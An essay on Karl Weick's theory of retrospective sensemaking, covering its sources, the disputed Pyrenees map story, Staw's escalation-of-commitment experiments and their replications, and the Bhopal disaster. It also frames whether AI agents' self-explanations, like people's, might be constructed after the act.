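# Retrospective sensemaking: how organizations construct reasons after they act, and whether AI-run organizations would do the same

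## What does it mean to say an organization acts first and finds its reasons later?

In organization studies, the theory of retrospective sensemaking holds that people in organizations often act before they can say what they are doing, and work out an explanation afterward. Its best-known author is the American social psychologist Karl Weick. Sensemaking means turning an unclear stream of events into an account people can act on. It is retrospective when they build that account from what they have already done or said.

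Suppose a wholesaler of kitchen equipment runs short of floor space, and the warehouse manager signs a one-year lease on a second building across town. Eight months later, a flood closes the main warehouse for three weeks. The firm ships orders from the second building, and customers hardly notice. In the next annual report, the directors write of "our two-site strategy, which protects customers from disruption". Nobody at the firm had spoken of a two-site strategy before the flood. The directors need not be lying. They looked back at what the firm had done, saw that it made good sense, and described it as a strategy.

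In the ordinary picture of organized action, the reason exists before the act, in somebody's head or in the minutes of a meeting. Leaders have goals, compare the options and decide, and the organization carries out the decision. Economists gave this picture its purest form in the agent who maximizes utility with perfect information. Herbert Simon, whose *Administrative Behavior* (1945) is a classic of the field, thought that agent unrealistic and proposed "bounded rationality" instead, in which managers have limited information and limited ability to calculate. But Simon's managers still decide before they act.

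Weick reversed the usual order of thought and action. *On the way to Ithaka* (Tsoukas, Patriotta and colleagues, 2020) calls this a "temporal inversion" in which cognition follows action. Weick liked to put it as a question: "how can I know what I think till I see what I say?" He also liked Kierkegaard's remark that people live life forwards and understand it backwards. In *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, Weick (2020) quotes the less familiar half of that passage, where Kierkegaard adds that nobody ever fully understands life at any given moment, because time never stops to let anyone look back from a fixed point. Even an honest account of what a firm was doing is therefore provisional.

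Tsoukas and colleagues stress that members of an organization act from habits and prior judgments they picked up on the job, so acting first does not mean acting blindly. The warehouse manager already knew how to lease a building, and the explicit, general statement of what the lease was for came later.

One of Weick's own examples shows how easily we can confuse the claim that we should study how people interpret situations rather than how they choose with the claim that interpretation comes after action. In April 1994, two F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. In his book on the incident, Scott Snook concluded that it was unhelpful to ask why the pilots "decided" to fire, and better to ask what the situation meant to them. Weick cites this conclusion with admiration. But the pilots took the helicopters for hostile ones before they fired, so the case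 supports the first claim and gives much less support to the second.

### The definition

In 2005 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld defined sensemaking as "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". "Ongoing" and "are doing" mean that people are still in the middle of events, so their account of the last step shapes the next one. "Plausible" is a weaker requirement than "accurate", since the account only has to be coherent enough for people to carry on. "Rationalize" can mean putting something into good order or inventing respectable reasons for something one did for other reasons. The definition covers both meanings, and a reader who notices only the second will think Weick more cynical than he was.

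As early as 1969, Weick wrote that people make their past deeds appear sensible both to themselves and to those they feel accountable to. The wholesaler's directors are writing the annual report for shareholders, but they will read it too, and next year they may budget for two sites because they now have a two-site strategy.

The usual defence of settling for a plausible account is practical. In *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, a tribute from the Academy of Management, Butcher quotes the Oxford scholar Sally Maitlis as saying that people in ambiguous situations need accounts that let them keep acting, provided those accounts stay open to revision. Her example is the first weeks of Covid-19. Governments had to treat the virus as flu-like, airborne or containable before anyone could be sure, and their measures then changed where it spread and where it became visible.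 Weick calls this enactment, which means acting in a way that creates part of the situation one then has to interpret. Maitlis also warns that the first plausible story relieves anxiety and so makes leaders less receptive to information that does not fit.

### Four things "the reason" can mean

Whether reasons come after acts depends largely on what counts as a reason. Someone who asks why the wholesaler leased a second building could get four different answers, each correct in its own way.

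The manager answers that pallets were blocking the aisles and the landlord had offered two months rent-free. These are *motivating reasons*, considerations that someone acted on and that were present at or before the act.

Suppose an auditor later finds that the firm's ordering software had been rounding every order up to a full pallet, so stock had slowly increased for a year. This is a *cause nobody had in mind*. It explains the lease at least as well as the manager's answer does, but it was no one's reason for acting, because no one knew about it.

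Protection against floods is a *justification*, a consideration that someone offers to show that an act was right or sensible. Two sites do offer that protection, and they did on the day the manager signed, whether or not anyone thought of it. A justification can be sound even if it played no part in bringing the act about.

The sentence in the annual report is the *official account*, the explanation that the organization gives in its own name. An account is any statement of why something was done, true or false, and an official account may contain any of the other kinds of material. Here the directors presented a justification as a motive, because the word "strategy" implies that somebody was aiming at something. The sentence would have been true if they had written that the second building turned out to protect customers from disruption.

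Given these distinctions, "finds its reasons later" can mean three things, and some are much stronger claims than others. It can mean that official accounts come after acts, which is often true and rarely surprising, since someone has to write them. It can mean that people discover new justifications after an act, which is also unremarkable, since they learn what the act led to. The more substantial claim is that before the act there was no motivating reason, or none resembling the one people later give. A late official account is poor evidence for that claim. The manager of the wholesaler, for example, had a good motivating reason that never appeared in the annual report.

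A contemporaneous record, meaning a document, message or recording made at the time of the act or before it, would settle the matter. For example, an email from the manager to the landlord about blocked aisles would show what he had in mind. Finding no such email would show little, because people do not write down everything they think. Organizations also raise a difficulty that a single person does not, because their members may act for different reasons. Perhaps the finance director countersigned the lease to use up a budget before the year closed. Each person would then have had a motivating reason, but it would still be unclear what "the firm's reason" was, or whether the phrase referred to anything before the directors supplied an answer.

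Weick's terms do not distinguish these senses. In *Of Organizing and Sensemaking*, a history of his thought, Glynn and Watkiss (2020) describe sensemaking as interpretation by which people seek to explain and justify previous actions, but a reason can do just one of these. The blocked aisles explain the lease without making it look especially wise, while flood protection only makes it look wise.

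### Where the idea came from

The idea's philosophical root is the work of Alfred Schutz, an Austrian-born social theorist who published his main book, on the meaningful construction of the social world, in 1932. Schutz held that experience has no separate, meaningful parts while a person is immersed in it, and that it becomes meaningful when the person looks back and picks out a stretch that is already over. He argued that this applies even to planning, because a planner imagines the act as already finished, in the future perfect ("I shall have leased a building"), and looks back on it from there. Tsoukas and colleagues connect this argument to Weick's claim that action comes before thought, but it gives that claim only limited support. The planner imagines looking back before the real act takes place, so Schutz's theory still allows reasons to come first, and he himself described one kind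 of motive that is directed at the future.

Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist who read Schutz as a graduate student, used the idea in empirical research. *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures (1959)* (Garfinkel, 2019), a conference paper published in full only sixty years after he gave it, is dedicated to Schutz. It sets out a programme he called ethnomethodology, the study of the rules by which people in everyday situations decide that an inference or a finding is correct. He applied it to jurors and business executives as readily as to physicists. In this approach, a "fact" is a proposition that people treat as correct grounds for further inference and action, which is close to what Weick later wanted from an account.

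Garfinkel's studies of jurors, which he called illustrative, are striking early evidence for this idea. In 1953 and 1954, researchers at the University of Chicago Law School secretly recorded real jury deliberations. Garfinkel and Saul Mendlovitz compared the transcripts with later interviews of the jurors, who still did not know they had been taped. In the deliberations, jurors pieced together a version of events that all of them could accept as what had actually happened. They relied on what "everyone knows" and used only as much logic as the question required. After reaching a verdict, they went back to find the "why" and gave their deliberations the orderly, official form expected of a jury's decision. Garfinkel wrote in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) that "the outcome comes before the decision", whereas on the textbook view jurors first grasp the conditions for a correct verdict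 and then apply them to the evidence.

The study's design is good because it compares what jurors said afterwards with a recording of what they said at the time. But the finding is narrower than the claim that people act first and find their reasons later. Before they reached a verdict, jurors were already weighing credible witnesses against untrustworthy ones and relevant points against irrelevant ones. On Garfinkel's account, they understood only afterwards what would make the decision a *correct* one. In the terms used above, the justification and the official account came late, but the motivating reasons may well have been there all along. Jurors are also legally required to decide in a prescribed way, which presumably makes them more likely to give a tidy official version. Garfinkel thought that sociologists, too, often settle on a research design while writing up their results, and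 that the published article then reads as though they had followed the design from the beginning.

Social psychologists proposed two rival explanations for why people find reasons after they act. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) says that people feel discomfort when something they have done clashes with what they believe, and often relieve it by changing the belief. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, then paid them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students who got one dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got twenty. Festinger's explanation was that one dollar, unlike twenty, was too little to justify the lie, so those students changed their opinion to match what they had said. Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s that no discomfort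 is needed, because people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, especially when they have little else to go on.

Festinger's explanation assumes that the student already had an opinion and changed it after lying, while Bem's allows that the student had hardly any opinion to change. Weick knew this literature well because he had worked on dissonance himself, in the first article from his doctoral dissertation, in 1964. But the experiments studied what individuals think of a task after praising it, not how an organization explains a decision such as leasing a building.

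Weick (1936 to May 2026) brought these ideas together in *The Social Psychology of Organizing*, published in 1969 and heavily revised in 1979, and treated sensemaking in full in *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995). He later recalled that the ideas took shape while officials in Washington were justifying more resources for a war in Vietnam that the United States was plainly losing, and that rationality seemed to him then to have a "retrospective core". Tsoukas and colleagues note that he called parts of his work speculative, used natural selection openly as a metaphor, and wrote to provoke theorizing in his readers. He did not present the books as proof, so evidence from other researchers is needed to show how often organizations find their reasons after they act.

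### Terms for the AI case

The same question now arises for machines. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to what a user writes. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to act over many steps, such as searching files, sending messages and placing orders. The chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers or acts. A self-explanation is the model's answer when someone later asks why it acted. An AI-run organization is a firm, bureau or other operation in which AI agents make most of the working decisions. If an agent had leased the wholesaler's second building, its chain of thought would seem to correspond to the manager's email, and its self-explanation to the directors' sentence in the annual report, but both comparisons need to be tested against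 evidence.

When people in an organization explain an act afterwards, do they recover reasons that existed before it or construct new ones? Is the answer the same when AI agents act and then explain what they did?

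## How does action turn into an account, on Weick's theory?

Weick describes a cycle in which something changes, people act on part of it, settle on an interpretation of what happened, and keep that interpretation for next time. He took the outline from a theory of cultural evolution, and his departures from that theory explain much of what is distinctive in his view of reasons.

### From variation to enactment

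Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued in a 1965 essay that customs and institutions can evolve much as species do. People try different ways of doing something (variation), some work better than others (selection), and people keep copying those (retention). Nobody has to foresee which variant will work. A village might end up with a good method of storing grain without anyone understanding why it worked, because the households that stored grain badly went hungry or copied their neighbours. Variation and retention conflict, since people who copy perfectly never try anything new.

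Weick kept the outline of the evolutionary model but changed most of its parts. He lists the changes in *Unplugged*, his 2015 review of his own 1979 book. He replaced variation with enactment and moved the environment's influence from selection to enactment. He replaced the selection of individuals with people's selection of interpretations. He also added feedback from retention to both earlier steps, on the condition that people partly trust and partly distrust what they have retained.

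In Campbell's version, the environment determines what survives, so a bad granary fails whatever people think of it, whereas in Weick's version people choose the reading of events that makes sense, which can still be false. Tsoukas and colleagues point out that an organization then has direct contact with outside events only when it acts, so members who rely heavily on retained beliefs can isolate themselves in a world of their own making. Weick conceded in 2015 that his enthusiasm for enactment had drawn attention away from changes in the environment.

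Unlike enactment, variation in Campbell's model can also be haphazard. Weick (1988), in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, describes enactment in two steps. People use their preconceptions to single out part of what is going on. They then act on that part, again guided by preconceptions, and often push it in the direction they expected. Although Weick's theory is famous for putting action before thought, it includes more thought before action than Campbell's model, from which it came.

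### The cycle and the recipe

The cycle begins with what Weick calls ecological change, meaning any event or anomaly that catches someone's attention. Enactment follows, and usually leaves people with something equivocal, a word Weick preferred to "ambiguous" because it suggests several meanings rather than none. In selection, people try out interpretations drawn from past experience until one makes reasonable sense of the situation. In retention, they store the result as a cause map, a set of if-then beliefs linking actions to outcomes. They then use the map to form expectations about new events and to label old ones.

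In the 1970s, Weick and two colleagues developed cause maps, which are diagrams of variables and causes, from a year's observation of a jazz orchestra in Utrecht. He later came to think the maps were too restrictive. In the 2015 review, he wrote that they were a tidy way to present data but did little to help the musicians who had supplied it.

Weick's recipe, "how can I know what I think till I see what I say?", follows the same cycle, with saying as enacting, seeing as selecting, and thinking as retaining. For example, one of the wholesaler's directors, asked at a dinner about the second warehouse, might hear herself mention the flood and conclude that she has always worried about floods. In Weick's 1988 account, talk leaves traces, which the speaker examines to infer what she thinks. That thought then becomes a preconception that affects what she says next and how she hears it.

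A loop like this could lose touch with everything outside it. In 1988 Weick thought this seldom happens, because preconceptions are usually weak, actions novel and memories flawed. But his 2015 summary of the earlier book describes organizations enclosed by their own self-fulfilling prophecies. A field experiment he ran with two colleagues in 1973 at least shows that the effect exists. They gave jazz orchestras the same new music and presented it as the work of either a highly credible composer or a less credible one. The orchestras played more attentively when they believed the composer was highly credible, and their performances then seemed to confirm that belief.

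### A puzzling gauge, twice round

In the 1988 article, Weick sketches a control room where a gauge shows an unexpected rise in temperature. The people there might tap the gauge, call the supervisor, carry on with a tea break or walk out to look at the tank. In this passage, he calls it enactment only once the response has produced a stimulus that would not otherwise have existed, such as whatever the needle does after the tap. His sketch goes little further, so the details below are invented to carry it through two full rounds.

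An operator has worked the same panel for six years and has learned that its gauges become unreliable when the electricity supply fluctuates. At 2.10 the dial for tank four climbs eight degrees. She has also half noticed a change in the sound of a pump, but she focuses on the dial. She taps the glass, as she has many times before, and the needle drops back three degrees. The needle may have been sticking, the supply may have dipped and recovered, or the drop may have had nothing to do with the tap. She decides that the needle was sticking and writes in the log, "Tank 4 gauge sticking. Tapped to free it." From now on she believes that when that dial climbs, tapping it will correct the reading.

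At 3.20 the needle climbs again, higher than before. She taps the gauge at once, because an hour earlier she concluded that the needle was sticking, but it barely moves. She could blame worse sticking, but she asks a colleague to check the tank. He finds the wall warm and opens the cooling valve, and ten minutes later the needle comes down. In her handover note she writes: "Monitored rising temperature in tank 4 from 2.10. Confirmed and corrected at 3.30."

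| Moment | What existed beforehand | What came afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The tap at 2.10 | A habit of tapping; a belief that these gauges misbehave; a wish to know whether to worry | A drop in the needle |
| The log entry | The same belief; the drop | "Sticking" as the diagnosis, and "to free it" as the purpose of the tap |
| The tap at 3.20 | The new if-then belief; a tank that has had over an hour to warm up because nobody looked at it | A needle that hardly moves; the colleague's report; the effect of the valve |
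| The handover note | The log entry and everything since | "Monitored from 2.10" as a description of what she had been doing |

The log entry, written at the time, shows that at 2.10 she thought she was freeing a stuck needle, not monitoring a rising temperature. The handover note is not quite false, since she did watch the dial and the tank probably was warming, but it gives her a purpose she did not have. The log entry may do the same on a smaller scale, because before she tapped the glass she had no particular view about whether the needle was sticking. But she already had a motivating reason to tap it, which was that she wanted to know whether to worry.

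The request to the colleague matters for Weick's account of feedback because at 3.20 she relied on past experience when she acted but questioned it when she interpreted the result. Weick recommended this combination from 1969 onwards. He got the idea from Campbell, who held that when two opposed tendencies both help survival, alternating between them is better than averaging them. Weick's later example is a protocol for wildland firefighters. They rely on what they know about the fire when they post lookouts and keep in communication, but they also mark escape routes and safety zones in case that knowledge is wrong.

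### The seven properties

In *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995), Weick described seven properties of sensemaking. It is retrospective, it depends on people's sense of who they are, and it aims at plausibility more than accuracy. It is also social, ongoing, enactive (people produce part of what they interpret) and reliant on a few cues extracted from many. The operator wrote for the next shift, in terms her colleagues had taught her, so her account was social from the start. Events were ongoing, and she could identify ten past two as the beginning of an episode only in retrospect. She used the dial as her cue, although she could have used the pump.

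Psychologists usually treat hindsight as a source of error, because people who know how something turned out overestimate how foreseeable it was. Weick called it "less a bias than normal functioning", because people can attend only to what has already happened, even if it happened a second ago. That is fair, but looking back can lead people to invent facts as well as discover them. The operator learned that the tank had been warming at 2.10, which she hadn't known at the time. She also came to describe herself as having monitored it, though she hadn't. Weick's "retrospective" covers both discovery and invention, so anyone who wants to know whether an organization's stated reasons are real has to distinguish the two.

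People also construct accounts that protect their identity, a bias that hindsight alone would not produce. Once everyone knows that the tank was hot, "monitored" makes the operator sound more careful than "tapped to free it" does. In his 2020 essay, Weick discusses a study of a hospital and the community services it dealt with. Their patients kept coming back, and their staffs increasingly thought each other incompetent. He suggests that as more facts clash with a belief such as "I am professionally competent," people put more of their sensemaking into protecting it. They may decide that the government forced the relationship on them, or that cleaning up the other side's mistakes proves how good they are. If this is right, researchers should find that later accounts differ from earlier records more often in flattering ways than in unflattering ones.

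Weick's position on plausibility changed over time. In 1979 he wrote that once people have imposed a construction on a stream of experience, it is "nonsense" to call it right or wrong, and that one can only say there are other, perhaps more interesting, ways to read the experience. This is hard to accept for a warming tank. In 1988 he was more careful. He questioned the significance of reactors, pipes and valves but not their existence, and he saw a first plausible justification as a way for people to get their bearings and then build a fuller and more accurate view. This adds to Maitlis's practical defence: acting on a good-enough account brings information that waiting does not. Weick recognized the danger, and described the choice as one between "dangerous action which produces understanding and safe inaction which produces confusion".

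### The map of the Pyrenees

Weick's favourite illustration of plausibility was a war story about soldiers lost in the Alps who found their bearings with a map of the Pyrenees. A young Hungarian lieutenant sent out a scouting party, and then it snowed for two days. When the men did not return, he believed he had sent them to their deaths, but on the third day they walked back into camp. They told him they had given up hope until one of them discovered he was carrying a map. The map calmed them, so they sat out the storm and then worked out where they were. The lieutenant discovered the mistake when he asked to see the map.

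Weick presented the story as a real event in a 1982 article with Robert Swieringa. He set it in Switzerland, though the troops were Hungarian. In 2006, Thomas Basbøll, a writing consultant at Copenhagen Business School, and Henrik Graham published a note, *Substitutes for strategy research*, in the journal *ephemera*. They traced the wording to a poem by Miroslav Holub, a Czech immunologist, which appeared in translation in the *Times Literary Supplement* in 1977. *Karl Weick and I* (Basbøll, 2006) prints passages from both versions side by side. In those passages, Weick's version adds two words to Holub's and otherwise differs only in line breaks and punctuation.

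The journal invited Weick to reply. He wrote that he had lost the original by the time he saw a use for the story, had reconstructed it as best he could, and had credited Holub in new work once a colleague told him the source. He would do the same again, except that he would add a footnote reading "source unknown". Basbøll answered that the later credits still lacked quotation marks, and that Weick had most likely copied the text word for word into his notes and forgotten to mark it as a copy. Weick's reply is itself a retrospective account, given more than twenty years after the act, and it can be checked against a record. His version matches its source almost word for word, which is unlikely for a reconstruction from memory, though he may well have believed his account. Basbøll's charges also went beyond the map story. Foss (2010), in *Pomo Periscope XX*, reproduces the abstract of a later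 paper in which Basbøll alleges plagiarism and misreading in three places in the 1995 book.

It is unclear whether the story is true. The statistician Andrew Gelman set out its history in a blog post, *"Any old map will do" meets "God is in every leaf of every tree"* (Gelman, 2012), drawing on Basbøll's research. The story is older than the poem. A medical researcher, Oscar Hechter, told it in conference proceedings in 1972 and said he got it from Albert Szent-Györgyi, the discoverer of vitamin C, who had served in the First World War. Basbøll found no trace of it in Szent-Györgyi's own writings, so it seems to rest on one man's telling.

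Gelman is more troubled by how the moral kept changing. In Hechter's version, the map's only clear effect was to calm the men enough to make sensible decisions. By the mid-1980s, after Weick had told the story to a Wall Street executive, the lesson was that any old map will do when you are lost. In 1995, it was that leaders should give people confidence, get them moving and make sure they watch closely for cues. In a 1998 talk, it was that any old story will do. In *When do stories work?*, Gelman and Basbøll (2014) argue that a story can count as evidence only if existing theories do not easily explain it and its details are fixed firmly enough to challenge a new theory. With the source gone, Weick could fit the details to whatever lesson he was teaching.

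Weick did not claim to prove anything. He wrote in the 2015 review that the evidence he cared about was what a citation evokes in the reader's own experience. That is candid, but it does not help a reader who wants to know how often wrong maps turn out well. A commenter on Gelman's post, apparently Basbøll, complains that Weick gives no way to tell when a false map will do and when it will lead people off a cliff. Parties that died following a wrong map also left no accounts to compare with those of the survivors.

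Without the soldiers' story, Weick can still say that people act on accounts that are merely plausible, as Garfinkel's jurors roughly did when they pieced together a version of events everyone could accept. But he loses his best-known support for the bolder idea that acting on a wrong account tends to work out. A more cautious version is that a wrong account does least harm when acting on it quickly produces signs that it is wrong and somebody is looking for them. The operator's second tap was useful for that reason. The slogan left out this condition, which the 1995 version of the moral had included, even though Weick's own article on the Bhopal gas disaster had described assumptions that people there examined far too late.

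If the story is true, it also supports Weick's theory, whether or not wrong maps are useful. In the version he printed, the soldiers say that they found their bearings with the map. Their account of their survival was sincere and plausible but mistaken, because the wrong map could not have guided them in the way they thought.

### The restatements of 2005 and 2020

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld restated the theory in 2005 in *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking*, which fits all seven properties into one sentence and still cites Campbell's 1965 essay. But they wanted sensemaking to become more future-oriented and "less sedentary and backward looking", with more room for emotion and for people's efforts to persuade others of their reading. Glynn and Watkiss trace a further shift, in which sensemaking was one component of organizing in 1979 but by 2005 had become the process by which people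 organize. They regard this as a change of emphasis more than of substance.

In the 2020 essay, the sequence runs from flux to hunches to words to actions, and back to flux. Weick presents it as equivalent to the 1969 cycle, but the two match only loosely. The 1969 cycle began with an act, while in the 2020 version people have a hunch and put it into words before they act. A loop can be entered at any point, but it still takes some effort to read the 2020 version as a theory in which thought follows action.

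He also adopted Jörgen Sandberg and Haridimos Tsoukas's distinction between the sense people have of a situation while they are absorbed in it and the deliberate sensemaking they turn to when something interrupts them. Weick warned that because absorbed experience is fleeting and hard to see, researchers are tempted to assume that sensemaking happens mainly when people deliberately look back. This warning applies to much of the evidence on organizations' reasons, because annual reports and inquiry testimony consist almost entirely of deliberate looking back. Weick also admitted in the essay that he had left the body out of sensemaking, partly because he spent his days at a desk.

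### What comes before the act

Weick wrote in 1988 that "action precedes cognition", but he also argued in the same article that people bring preconceptions to their actions. Even an explorer in unknown country at least expects that what looks senseless now will turn out to have made sense once he has explored it. Weick also quotes a Union Carbide manual that told operators the situation would determine the appropriate action, and he replies that preconceptions determine it more often.

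So Weick's claim is narrower than the slogan. Habits, expectations and earlier conclusions guide people's actions, but people often lack a specific understanding of the situation and of what their own act amounts to. They form that understanding afterwards, from what the act left behind, and it becomes one of the preconceptions behind the next act. On this theory, people can still have motivating reasons, and their later accounts can be true.

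Weick mentions decision-making only once in the 1979 book. He describes deciding as selecting an interpretation of the world, extrapolating from it, and using the result to constrain what one does next. A decision in this sense comes before the acts it constrains and could contain the reason for them. Weick later wished he had written more on the subject, and explained that his research had dealt with behaviour before and after decisions, not with how they are made. This is a large gap in a theory that people often cite against the idea that organizations decide first and act second.

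The loop makes it hard to settle whether action or preconception generally comes first. A follower of Weick can trace any preconception back to an earlier action, and a critic can look for a still earlier preconception behind that action. But one can ask whether the reason people now give for a particular act existed, in that form, before they acted. For the operator's "monitored from 2.10", one can answer this from the log, because she wrote the first entry before she knew how the shift would end. For "tapped to free it", there is no earlier record, and she may not know herself whether she had that reason beforehand.

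## Why do some actions acquire reasons that nobody will give up?

The control-room operator began to doubt that the needle was sticking as soon as a second tap failed to bring it down. She could easily change her mind, since only the next shift would read the log. It is harder for the kitchen wholesaler's directors, who have told shareholders about a two-site strategy. If the second building turns out to be a waste of money, they cannot give it up without explaining what became of the strategy.

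Gerald Salancik, an American organization theorist, proposed an explanation for this difference in 1977. He thought that people's own acts commit them to whatever beliefs make those acts look sensible. An act commits people most when they chose it freely, did it in public and cannot easily undo it.

Each condition removes an excuse for the act. People who acted on orders can attribute the reasons to someone else. If nobody saw the act, they can play it down or deny it, and if they can reverse it, they can call it a mistake instead of defending it. Someone who has lost all three excuses still has to explain the act, and the most comfortable explanation left is that it was a good idea. Drawing on Salancik, Weick wrote in a 1988 article that a casual explanation will do for most acts, but that people search harder for one when more is at stake. He thought the explanations they find are often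 stronger than beliefs formed in less binding circumstances. In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, the students who lied for one dollar had lost much the same excuses, while those paid twenty could still give the money as their reason.

None of this shows that people invent the reason after they act. If challenged about the lease, the warehouse manager might stubbornly defend it by talking about blocked aisles, which really were his reason for signing. Under Salancik's conditions, we would expect people to explain a binding act more and back away from it less. Whether they also invent a reason depends on what reason they had before, and whether it still sounds good enough.

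### From justification to assumption

Weick argued that once people have justified a binding act, they tend to keep the justification and eventually take it for granted. It then guides what they notice and do, and their later actions often produce results that seem to confirm it.

Suppose that in the wholesaler's second year the directors hire a manager for the new site and choose suppliers who can deliver to two addresses. When the lease runs out, they renew it "because we have a two-site strategy". The minutes would show a motivating reason, stated before the renewal and responsible for it. An investigator who examined only the renewal would correctly conclude that the directors decided before they acted, but would miss that they first thought of the reason after the flood.

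Weick valued justifications for helping people orient themselves, but he thought that firmly held ones also created blind spots. People who have publicly declared a gauge broken will be slow in an emergency to consider that it might be working. He therefore advised anyone looking for hidden dangers to find out who was "on record" with claims they could not take back about equipment or staff, because those claims would have had the least scrutiny.

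### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw, an American organizational psychologist, ran the best-known test of whether people defend choices they are responsible for. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a company's financial executive. Profits had declined for ten years in both of the company's divisions, consumer products and industrial products. The company had $10 million for research and development, all of which would go to one division. Some students chose the division themselves and briefly justified their choice in writing. Others read that a different executive had already chosen.

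The students then saw results for the next five years. In some versions the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and in others the reverse had happened. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave the chosen division the most, far more than students who had inherited the same failure from someone else.

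The comparison with students who inherited the failure matters because nobody can say how the money should have been split. Staw (1981) pointed out in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* that people can often recover their losses after a setback by committing more. But the case for rescuing a division should be the same whoever backed it first. Staw concluded that the students responsible for the earlier decision were justifying it, and researchers have called the pattern escalation of commitment ever since.

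But Staw observed how the students allocated money and inferred their motive. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) describes two other explanations. One is that responsible students see the bad results as their own loss, and people facing losses take more risks. The other, simpler explanation is that students who chose consumer products presumably preferred that division and may still prefer it after five bad years, whereas many of those who inherited the choice would have picked the other division. In that case, the students didn't need to construct a new reason, because they still held the one they had before the first investment, despite the evidence against it. The experiment is therefore weaker support for retrospective sensemaking than it looks.

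### How well the effect has held

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw had. They found no sign of escalation. People gave more money to whichever division was doing better, and it made no difference whether they had chosen it. Unlike Staw, the researchers did not ask responsible participants to write down their reasons, because they thought that Staw's hypothesis did not require it and that writing might improve people's memory of the case. In Salancik's terms this was a serious omission, because a signed reason helps make a choice hard to disown.

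Schultze and colleagues did ask for reasons, and their results were still mixed. In their first experiment, 269 students in Göttingen worked through a German version of Staw's case, with €8 million to divide at the end. Most could first request further information about the company, although the experimenters then had them decide without reading it. The average amounts they gave to the division that had received the first investment, in millions of euros, were:

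| Group | Division had succeeded | Division had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Made the first choice, could request information | 3.11 | 3.74 |
| Inherited the first choice, could request information | 4.08 | 3.60 |
| Made the first choice, no information on offer | 3.68 | 4.72 |

Among students who could request information, those who had chosen the failing division gave it only slightly more money than those who had inherited it. Escalation appeared in the bottom row, where students who had chosen the division gave it about a million more if it was failing than if it was successful. That row includes no students who inherited the choice, so we can't tell whether the students gave more to defend their own decision or because they believed a struggling division needed more help.

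Other tests have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues list an earlier study that found escalation in simulated management decisions, another that did not find it in marketing, and a third that found it among German but not Chinese participants. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people responded differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they were responsible for the investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plan in advance, reported only "partial support" for Staw. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the entry for the original study in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts and classes one as failed and the other as mixed.

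The atlas also has evidence on the public part of commitment. Its entry for a later study of ways to reduce escalation, FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, records a failed 2021 attempt to reproduce the effects of making people accountable for their decisions. When the first experiment did not work, the researchers ran a second with stronger accountability than in the original study.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled the literature's results in a meta-analysis to compare how well rival theories explain escalation, with responsibility as one of many proposed causes. Pooling can't remove the doubt that the replications raise, because journals have tended to prefer positive findings. Evidence from real decisions helps more. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied commercial lending and found that escalation weakened when a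 bank changed the person in charge of a loan or monitored that person more closely. This fits the idea that people defend their own choices, though a new lender may simply have a different opinion of the borrower. Some lenders resisted downgrading a borrower's risk rating when a downgrade would bring the bank's intervention, and committed more to the borrower instead.

Personal responsibility sometimes makes people persist with a failing choice, but not reliably, and Staw's result is too fragile to support, on its own, a theory of how organizations acquire their reasons. The later experiments are still useful for understanding Weick's blind spots. A small study from 1987, with 12 people in each condition, had seemed to show that people responsible for a failure look for information that supports them. They had mostly asked for a report on past projects. But that report also explained why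 projects had succeeded or failed, and a separate group of students, whom Schultze and colleagues asked to rate the material, judged it the most useful item for making a good decision. In the new experiments, responsible people did not favour supportive information when they chose what to read, but they were biased when they evaluated it, and this bias accounted for part of the extra money they put in. If that holds outside the laboratory, a committed manager may well read a critical report and then find reasons to discount it.

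### Bhopal

Weick's main case was the disaster at Bhopal, India, in December 1984, when a Union Carbide pesticide plant leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. He argued that three earlier commitments had made the danger hard to see.

The first was a decision to keep the dangerous production process secret, which managers justified by citing competitive advantage and the wish to avoid needless alarm. Workers were then slow to consider secrecy as part of the problem. On the night of the leak, staff sounded the warning siren only after gas had begun to escape, switched it off after five minutes, and restarted it only when gas had been escaping for an hour and a half.

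The second was the managers' public announcement that they had corrected every safety violation listed in a September 1982 report. Having said so, they took safety for granted and let it deteriorate in several places. That made the third decision look acceptable. The plant disconnected the refrigeration that kept the stored chemical cool because this seemed a fairly safe way to save electricity, cut costs and recover the coolant for use elsewhere. The chemical in Tank 610 later heated out of control, and the gas burst through the safety valve.

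If this is right, the second and third commitments show the whole sequence, in which a claim by managers became an assumption and then a reason for a later, more dangerous act. But the details fit Salancik's conditions only loosely. It is odd to call a decision to keep something secret a public one, and the plant could presumably have reconnected the refrigeration. Managers made the choices, but the blind spots Weick describes were partly those of the workers, who had not chosen secrecy and so should have been less bound by it. Saving electricity also sounds like an ordinary motive for switching something off. Weick cites no document from the time showing which reasons came before the decisions and which came after.

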